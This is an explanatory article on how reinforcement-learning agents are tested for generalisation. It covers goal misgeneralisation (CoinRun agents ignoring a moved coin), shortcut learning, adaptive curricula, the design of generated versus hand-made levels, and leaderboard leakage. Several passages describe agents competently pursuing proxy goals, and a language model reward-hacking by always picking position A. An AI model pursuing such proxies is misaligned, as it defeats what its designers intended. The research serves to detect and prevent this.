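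More seriously, companies might train models on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. The technical report argues that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, which used still pictures instead of games. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the ones it got right, millions of times. Private puzzles of the same kind are then no harder for the model than a new CoinRun level is for an agent that has trained on 16,000 others.

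As evidence, the report cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained the code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but not that it included millions of imitations. The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different in kind from the public ones so that imitations of the public games would be less useful. It later said that the public games are harder. Even if that is right, the protection still holds, because the private games can be easier and still differ in kind.

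The best safeguard would be to freeze a model before designing the games it will play, which would also have suited the Running game in AI-Olympics. The ARC Prize Foundation approximates this by releasing a new version of its benchmark about once a year. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

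## Can an agent pass on unseen levels and still have learned the wrong thing?

Yes, an agent can score well on thousands of held-out levels, which it can't have memorised, by learning a rule that works on all of them but isn't the one its designers wanted. In the best-known example, CoinRun agents could cross levels they had never seen, but they usually ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

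### The coin that moved

Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every CoinRun level, in training and in testing, so an agent could score equally well by looking for the coin or by running to the end.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a way to tell these two rules apart. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, far more than are needed to close CoinRun's generalisation gap, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the player could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

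Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. "Goal" here only describes the agent's behaviour, and its network need not represent one.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often collect it by running into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

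Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, checked more directly by making the coin invisible. The average reward hardly changed, so their agent had mostly been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

A small change to the training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and increasing that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin somewhere in the rightmost fifth of every training level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

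### Why more levels from the same generator don't help

Shah and colleagues trained their agent on about 100 million levels, 1,000 times as many as Langosco and colleagues had used, and it still ran past the coin. The reason is simple. Let π₁ be a policy that seeks the coin and π₂ one that runs to the right. If

$$R(\pi_1, c) = R(\pi_2, c) \quad \text{for every level } c \text{ the generator can make,}$$

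then the two policies have the same average score on any set of those levels. Both also have a generalisation gap of zero. Adding more levels, to either the training set or the test set, can't separate them.

The same is true of any regularity that all the levels share, even if the levels are made by hand. If the goal line in the AI-Olympics maze race had usually been on the same side of the map, agents could have learned to head that way, and the new maps wouldn't have exposed this.

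Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise moves. There must also be a proxy, a substitute goal that coincides with the real one in training but not in the test. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a problem for agents that have learned robust skills instead of memorising moves.

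These conditions make the failure possible but don't guarantee it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, "move right" is useful on every screen, while the coin comes into view only near the end. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of the problem. The correct option in training is always A, and the model learns to pick that position.

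### Corners, keys and colours

Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in three maze games.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | Goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

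In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it helped to collect every one, but in the test half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This worked less well than randomising 2% of coin positions in CoinRun, perhaps because an agent that runs to the corner still ends up close to the cheese.

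Maze II forces the agent to choose between colour and shape. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked its way. Later experiments make it less clear that such agents favour colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the picture for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in versions of it. Most agents trained to reach a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

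Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the network receives colour, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that finds its goal through the red channel will go for the gem, because a green line doesn't appear there. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects. Which channel an agent relied on could depend solely on the random seed for its training run. In another experiment, only one of 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing one agent may therefore reveal little about others trained the same way.

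In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and others with two goals in sequence. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result in Maze II.

The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent using some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts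 these preferences from an agent's training history, although so far only in small mazes.

### Reading the scoreboard

An agent can also rely on parts of the picture that have no effect on the game. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting. They trained agents on the 47 training levels of the Sonic benchmark and used saliency maps, which show the parts of the picture that most influence the agent's choices. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, the timer and background objects such as clouds.

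Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points on the training levels. A Sonic level unfolds in much the same way each time, so the timer on the scoreboard is a good guide to how far Sonic has got. An agent that can't see platforms or enemies must be doing something close to replaying a memorised sequence of actions.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training improved scores on the 11 held-out levels. The average rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Both gains are at least twice the standard deviation between runs (40), so they are probably real. But they are small compared with the drop from 5,000 points in training, so the scoreboard explains only a little of the agents' trouble with new levels.

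Held-out levels can expose overfitting to the timer, because 30 seconds on the timer corresponds to a different obstacle in each level. But the CoinRun agents' habit of running right works in every level the generator makes, so held-out levels can't expose it.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which rule an agent has learned, researchers have to test it on levels without the regularities that its training levels share. The most informative tests change as little as possible. The held-out theme in Obstacle Tower changed both textures and object shapes, so an agent's failure there doesn't show which of them it relied on. The one-tile edits in GVGAI were smaller, but the designer also moved the player.

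In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. For one test, they kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese, which gave them a map of where an agent can find the cheese and where it can't. Because only the cheese's position changes, a failure far from the corner can't be due to unfamiliar walls.

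Moving an object can rule out one explanation of an agent's behaviour and leave others open. When CoinRun agents ran past the moved coin, they might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which had always been next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, then kept going right, so it wasn't aiming for the wall.

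The policy had learned to move right, but the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had apparently learned to value the wall. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and peaked just before the agent passed through the wall.

Researchers can also hide part of the screen. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). When the researchers hid the opponent, an agent that had played very well could no longer catch the ball.

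Hiding an object could also confuse an agent simply because the picture looks unfamiliar. A second version of Pong helps to rule this out by keeping the opponent in view but stopping it from moving once it has returned the ball. Agents did worse there too. Delfosse and colleagues then built an agent that uses a list of objects and their relations instead of raw pixels. Removing the opponent's position from this list forced the agent to follow the ball.

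These shortcuts are hard to find by other means. In Pong, importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents that learned to copy an expert while a few pixels at the top of the screen revealed the expert's likely next move. The researchers couldn't tell these agents from a control group, whose extra pixels were random, just by watching them play.

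### Making the game easier

An agent may do worse on an altered game simply because the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and they made the cars stand still.

About 130 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. People clearly improved on 13 of the altered games. IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that coped best with altered games overall, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, which hadn't prevented such drops.

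Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their results show that the agents depended on something the changes had removed, but the agents had also never seen a road full of stationary cars in training. The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figure of 10 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games.

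### Early and late behaviour on a new level

An agent that starts with the wrong rule might correct it as it plays. Researchers can test this by comparing its behaviour early and late in its play on a new level.

This isn't possible in a single episode of CoinRun, because the first reward ends the episode. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also had no memory, so they couldn't have used any feedback during the episode.

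Shah and colleagues describe a three-dimensional game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see each gain or loss. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

In the test, the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It showed no sign of learning between the early and late parts of the episode. An agent that learned from its rewards would have followed at first, then started to explore once following led to losses.

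An agent might improve only because the later part of the level is easier. One way to check is to erase the agent's memory halfway through. If its performance falls back to where it began, the improvement must have come from what it remembered.

An agent's behaviour can also get worse as an episode goes on. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A 25-step test would have missed this. Agents trained on 100-step episodes correctly switched to apples.

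### Choosing training levels adaptively

Once researchers know that an agent runs to the corner rather than to the cheese, they can put the cheese elsewhere in the training levels. Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to prevent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which only a small share of levels separate the real goal from the proxy.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most one point in each of those levels, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, the agent may still always run to the corner. In a test where the cheese is always elsewhere, that agent could fail almost every time.

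Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)$$

An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore pick ones with the cheese elsewhere, even if its designers never anticipated this mistake. The researchers prove that if training brings an agent's worst-case regret within a small margin of the minimum, the agent's score on any mix of levels will be within that margin of the best possible.

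They tested the idea in three maze games, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. When they chose training levels at random, agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the share an agent needs depends on the game.

The adaptive methods needed fewer separating levels. They store levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often, and one of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the adaptive methods worked when 1% of levels were separating. The best version of ACCEL worked in all three games even at 0.001%.

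However, that version used a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze, which is impractical in most games. The alternative is to use the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so this method underestimated how much better they could do on those levels. With this method, ACCEL did worse than choosing levels at random.

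An adaptive method also can't select a level that never appears. When the original mix contained no separating levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. An adaptive method also needs a reward that is correct in these unusual levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards on levels with a moved coin. Their method, owned by the company Aligned AI, compared pictures from 50 such levels with what the agent had seen in training. It produced two possible goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of moved coins, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person choosing between them, collected 65.42%.

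### Was the goal ever clear?

It may seem unfair to call the CoinRun agent's goal wrong, because the training rewards did not favour collecting the coin over running right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. On this view, the designers made the mistake of not moving the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues partly accept the point, since they count choosing the yellow gem as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

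But an ambiguous goal is still a problem if the agent competently pursues the wrong version of it. An agent that can't navigate will mostly do nothing useful. The agent that followed its misguided partner collected so many penalties because it navigated very well. Langosco and colleagues argue that this could make goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than incompetence. Designers can't remove every ambiguity in advance, because training always leaves many features of the world unchanged.

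Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the rewards aren't ambiguous. When 1% of the mazes had cheese away from the corner, going to the cheese earned more reward overall than running to the corner, but agents trained on randomly chosen levels could still learn to run to the corner.

It is less clear how badly an agent must do before its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues require a low reward but never formally define "low". This matters in CoinRun because an agent that ignores the coin still collects it more than half the time.

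It is also unclear how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce it. But nobody planned for agents to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong, and researchers had trained agents on the game for about a decade before anyone noticed.

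## How do hand-made maps compare with generated levels as a test?

Generated levels show more precisely whether an agent has memorised its training levels, because organisers can test it on a thousand new ones instead of a handful. Hand-made maps are better for testing a particular skill, or a kind of novelty that a generator can't produce. But contests usually have very few hand-made maps, and these lose much of their usefulness once entrants have seen them or tuned their programs using scores on them. Several recent benchmarks combine the two approaches by having researchers choose what varies and a program generate the details.

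### Four designs compared

In the table, the entries for action replay and layout memorisation assume a zero-shot test.

| | Fixed hidden maps | Growing map pool | Shuffled task order | Generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action replay | Ruled out | Ruled out only in a map's first round | Not ruled out within a game | Ruled out |
| Layout memorisation | Ruled out | Ruled out only in a map's first round | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
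| Memorised task order | Not tested | Not tested | Ruled out | Not tested |
| Task recognition | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Test cases | 9 in GVGAI, 11 in the Retro Contest final | 2 new maps per round | 24 orders of 4 games, 720 of 6 | About 4.3 billion per Procgen game |
| Is the training range known? | Only partly, as entrants can add levels | Only partly, as entrants can alter maps | The games are known, but not how entrants trained | Yes, if the organisers run the training |
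| How it can leak | Repeated scores on the same maps | Entrants can train on each map after its first round | The order can't leak if it is redrawn each time | Repeated scores on the same seeds |

How much a good score means depends on the range of levels the agent trained on. In the Procgen contest, the organisers trained every agent themselves, and in one track they used exactly 200 levels per game. In AI-Olympics, entrants trained their own agents and used data augmentation, so outsiders can't tell how many different mazes an agent had practised on. The 2020 GVGAI competition had the same problem. Its hidden levels were edited copies of the training levels, and Hu and colleagues had trained the winning agent, Xybb, partly on their own edited copies, which may have resembled the organisers'.

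### How many levels a comparison needs

An agent's average score on a few levels depends partly on which levels they are. Suppose an agent's chance of success varies from level to level with a standard deviation of σ<sub>L</sub>, and its results on any one level vary from run to run with a standard deviation of σ<sub>R</sub>. If it plays *n* randomly chosen levels *m* times each, the standard error of its average score is

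$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. If an agent succeeds half the time on average and σ<sub>L</sub> = 0.4, the average variance between runs on the same level is 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.09, so σ<sub>R</sub> = 0.3.

| Levels | SE, 1 run per level | SE, 10 runs per level | SE, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
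| 11 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

A single run on each of 1,000 levels gives a far better estimate than any number of runs on three levels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. If a model always gets those questions either all right or all wrong, the whole group counts as one observation.

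This standard error matters only for conclusions about levels other than those three. Its formula assumes that the levels are a random sample. A generator can provide one, but a designer who makes three interesting levels doesn't, so the standard error is only a rough guide for hand-made maps.

Comparing two agents is easier if both play the same levels, since a level that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose their results on each level have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation across levels of 0.25, compared with 0.57 if each agent plays its own set of levels. A standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows the smallest difference in success rate that each design could reliably detect, ignoring variation between runs.

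| Test | Levels or games | Agents play different levels | Agents play the same levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New maps in one AI-Olympics round | 2 | Over 100 points | 50 points |
| Hidden levels of one GVGAI game | 3 | 91 points | 41 points |
| Obstacle Tower's hidden towers | 5 | 71 points | 32 points |
| Six sports in shuffled order | 6 | 65 points | 29 points |
| Retro Contest final | 11 | 48 points | 21 points |
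| A large generated test | 1,000 | 5 points | 2 points |

These figures use a normal distribution, which makes the smallest tests look better than they are. The contests also used different scoring systems, so the table shows the margin of error that each contest's number of levels allows, rather than the actual margin in its results.

Obstacle Tower had a generator but tested entries on only five towers, which lost most of the advantage of having one. If organisers ran 1,000 series of shuffled sports per agent, they could detect a difference of about six points in the share of series won. But those series would contain only six sports, so the results would reveal little about how the agents would do in others.

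Keshari found that the choice of levels can determine whether a result is statistically significant. The study compared two network designs on the Procgen game Heist, using three random draws from the same 100 held-out levels, with 128 episodes per draw. The p-value for the difference in scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the draws, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05. Procgen picks these levels afresh each time unless the researcher sets a seed, so two people testing the same trained agents can disagree about whether the difference is significant. Keshari recommends fixing the seed, which makes a test repeatable, but making it more precise requires more levels.

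Some recent tests use many levels with few repeated runs on each. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a simulated two-legged walker once on each of 1,000 terrains.

### What a seed doesn't control

A generator supplies many levels and lets researchers control exactly how many an agent trains on. The CoinRun experiment used this control to measure the point where agents stop memorising levels and start learning general rules. A seed also reproduces a level exactly, so other researchers can repeat the test. Because the training and test levels come from the same rules, they are about equally difficult on average, whereas hand-made sets often differ in difficulty. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in the first version of ARC-AGI, which used puzzles rather than games, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones.

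Kirk and colleagues make the main objection to generated levels. When a benchmark is controlled only by seeds, researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on, but very little else. They can't keep the walls the same and add more enemies, because one seed determines everything. If an agent does worse on new levels, they can't easily tell whether the layout, the colours or the number of enemies caused it. To find out, they would have to label the levels by hand or work out how the generator builds them.

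Seeds also make it hard to test whether an agent can combine things it has learned separately. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulation with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, one setting varies while the other stays at its normal value. The test then lowers both at once, so each value is familiar but the combination is new. Researchers can't easily arrange such a test with a seed-based generator, or even check that a combination hasn't already come up in training.

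If an agent trains on nearly all the seeds and is tested on the few left out, the test checks for little beyond memorising. Kirk and colleagues still think this should be the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning, since it is better than testing on the training levels. Their criticism doesn't make Procgen's results wrong, but it does limit what they show. The results can show that an agent fails on new levels but not why, and a good result covers only the kinds of variation built into the generator. For example, CoinRun agents passed on new levels because the generator never moved the coin.

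### Generators with adjustable settings

Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generation with settings that researchers can control. Obstacle Tower, for example, lets researchers choose the visual theme. In MiniHack, a toolkit for dungeon games, researchers can describe a level in as much detail as they like and have a program fill in the rest.

Several benchmarks from 2026 follow this approach:

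- **Text adventures.** *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) generates the rooms and the connections between them, while the researcher sets the number of objects. The program then locks 40% of the doors or containers, keeping the game solvable, and adds useless keys and other distractions.
- **Four-legged robots.** *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) tests simulated robots on seven types of terrain, such as stairs, slopes and trenches. Each has four levels of difficulty and 64 examples of each, for a total of 1,792.
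- **Tasks from Grand Theft Auto V.** Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, let a researcher ask for driving routes of, say, 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. A seed determines the rest, and the program rejects combinations that don't fit the map.

Controlled settings let researchers see where an agent fails, but they also divide the test into smaller parts. Under the same assumptions as before, with 64 terrains of one type and difficulty, researchers could reliably detect a difference between two robots no smaller than about 9 points if both cross the same terrains, or 20 if they don't. Each part therefore needs many levels of its own.

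Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) go furthest in isolating causes in *KAGE-Bench*. Their platform game has 93 settings, which they used to create 34 pairs of versions. In each pair, they trained PPO agents on one version and tested them on the other, which differed in one aspect of its appearance but had the same physics and rewards.

| What changed | Success in training version | Success in changed version |
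|---|---|---|
| The player's appearance | 76% | 60% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the level | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |

The filters reduced the distance that agents travelled by only 12%, so the agents could still move but rarely finished. A script that constantly runs right and jumps succeeded 59% of the time without looking at the screen. In five of the six groups, the trained agents did worse than that once the game's appearance had changed. (The script's total reward is far lower than theirs, because every jump costs points.)

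Testing one change at a time also suggests that training on several background colours helps agents handle new ones. Agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success rate when the background could be purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19%. A Procgen score couldn't have shown this, because Procgen's levels vary in colour and layout together.

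However, Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial run, to include both mild and severe failures, so the averages don't show how agents cope with visual changes in general. They also used each agent's best result from any point in training, which somewhat inflates the scores. A benchmark like this can only vary what its designers thought to make adjustable.

Language models may make new kinds of variation much easier to create. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlayTrain* that changing seeds and layouts is too limited a test. They have a language model rewrite the game itself, usually from a single prompt. One Q\*bert variant replaces the pyramid with a much larger flat map. A Breakout variant has smaller bricks and three balls, and a lost ball never comes back. If an agent failed at this version, researchers again couldn't tell which change caused the failure,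 but they could ask the model for three variants with one change each.

### What hand-made maps add

A designer can build a level around one idea, such as a shortcut that looks good but leads to a dead end. A generator might rarely or never produce such a level. *ARC-AGI-3* uses hand-made games, each with different rules. A benchmark can also combine both methods. *Kinetix* (2024), a benchmark of physics puzzles, provides a random level generator and 74 hand-designed levels, some of which test specific skills such as fine control or planning.

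Hand-made tests often come with results from people, which help to show whether an agent failed because it is weak or because the task is hard. Chen and colleagues built 150 test tasks by breaking down 75 missions from the game's main story. People succeeded in 90% of the tasks and the best model in 71%. On the eight flying tasks, the best model succeeded only 8% of the time, but people succeeded only 46% of the time, so the model's low score is partly due to the difficulty of flying. On tasks about escaping from pursuers, people succeeded 81% of the time and the best model 25%, which is much clearer evidence of a weakness in the model. People can play generated levels too, as they did in Obstacle Tower, but it is easier to check that every level is solvable when there are only a few. The organisers of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the still puzzles, kept only tasks that at least two people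 had solved (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

This care takes a lot of work, which is why there are so few hand-made levels. It also doesn't guarantee a good test. In the 2020 contest on the first ARC-AGI, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, and all of them used some form of brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concludes that a large part of the set was too easy to solve by searching through possible programs.

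Designers also have to decide how much the hidden levels should differ from the training levels. In the early GVGAI contests, they differed so much that a random player finished first or second. If the hidden tasks are too similar, developers can train a model on imitations, as may have happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. A generator with adjustable settings lets researchers increase the difference gradually and see where agents begin to fail.

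### How repeated submissions leak a hidden test

A contest with either kind of level adds developers who want to win and who change their agents between rounds. They try combinations that organisers might not have thought of. AI-Olympics participants told Wang and colleagues that they had used human demonstrations, self-play and hand-written opponents, among other methods. But developers also react to their scores, and every score gives them a little information about the hidden levels.

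Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of an agent to a leaderboard with five hidden levels, roughly as an average team did in the Retro Contest. Some levels will happen to suit one version better than another. With the same figures as before (a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8), the best version would score about 15 points above the average of the 20 by luck alone. With 1,000 hidden levels, it would score only about 1 point above.

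The problem gets worse if the team makes 20 more versions of the lucky winner and repeats the process, because the lucky gains add up. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Nobody needs to cheat for this to happen. The organisers of the ARC contests used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that they gave out about 10,000 scores in that time.

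Organisers often limit how many times a team can submit, or round the scores. Blum and Hardt propose a stricter rule, which they call the Ladder. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin; otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, a team can improve only about 20 times, however often it submits. With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the error is at most roughly proportional to

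$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies this by about 1.4 and the square root by 10. But the Ladder needs a large test. With 20 submissions and 11 levels, the expression comes to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the Ladder gives almost no protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works when the hidden set is small, and suggests blurring the result by scoring each submission on a random resample of the test cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a team with many accounts may also get round the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this problem by applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each team.

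The simplest safeguard is to keep a separate set of levels for the final ranking, as the Retro Contest did. The ARC organisers adopted this approach in 2025, with 120 tasks for the leaderboard and another 120 for the final ranking. That year, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, but the scores they saw during the contest came from the leaderboard tasks.

Leaks don't always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little in submissions from a real contest on the platform Kaggle. But game contests can reveal more than a score. The Retro Contest sent teams a video of each run, which showed them parts of the hidden level.

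With a generator, organisers can avoid most of this by drawing new levels for every submission. Comparisons become less precise because agents no longer play the same levels, but with 1,000 levels the smallest detectable difference rises only from about 2 points to 5. A test with 11 hand-made maps would need 11 new maps for every submission, and could still detect only differences of about 48 points or more.
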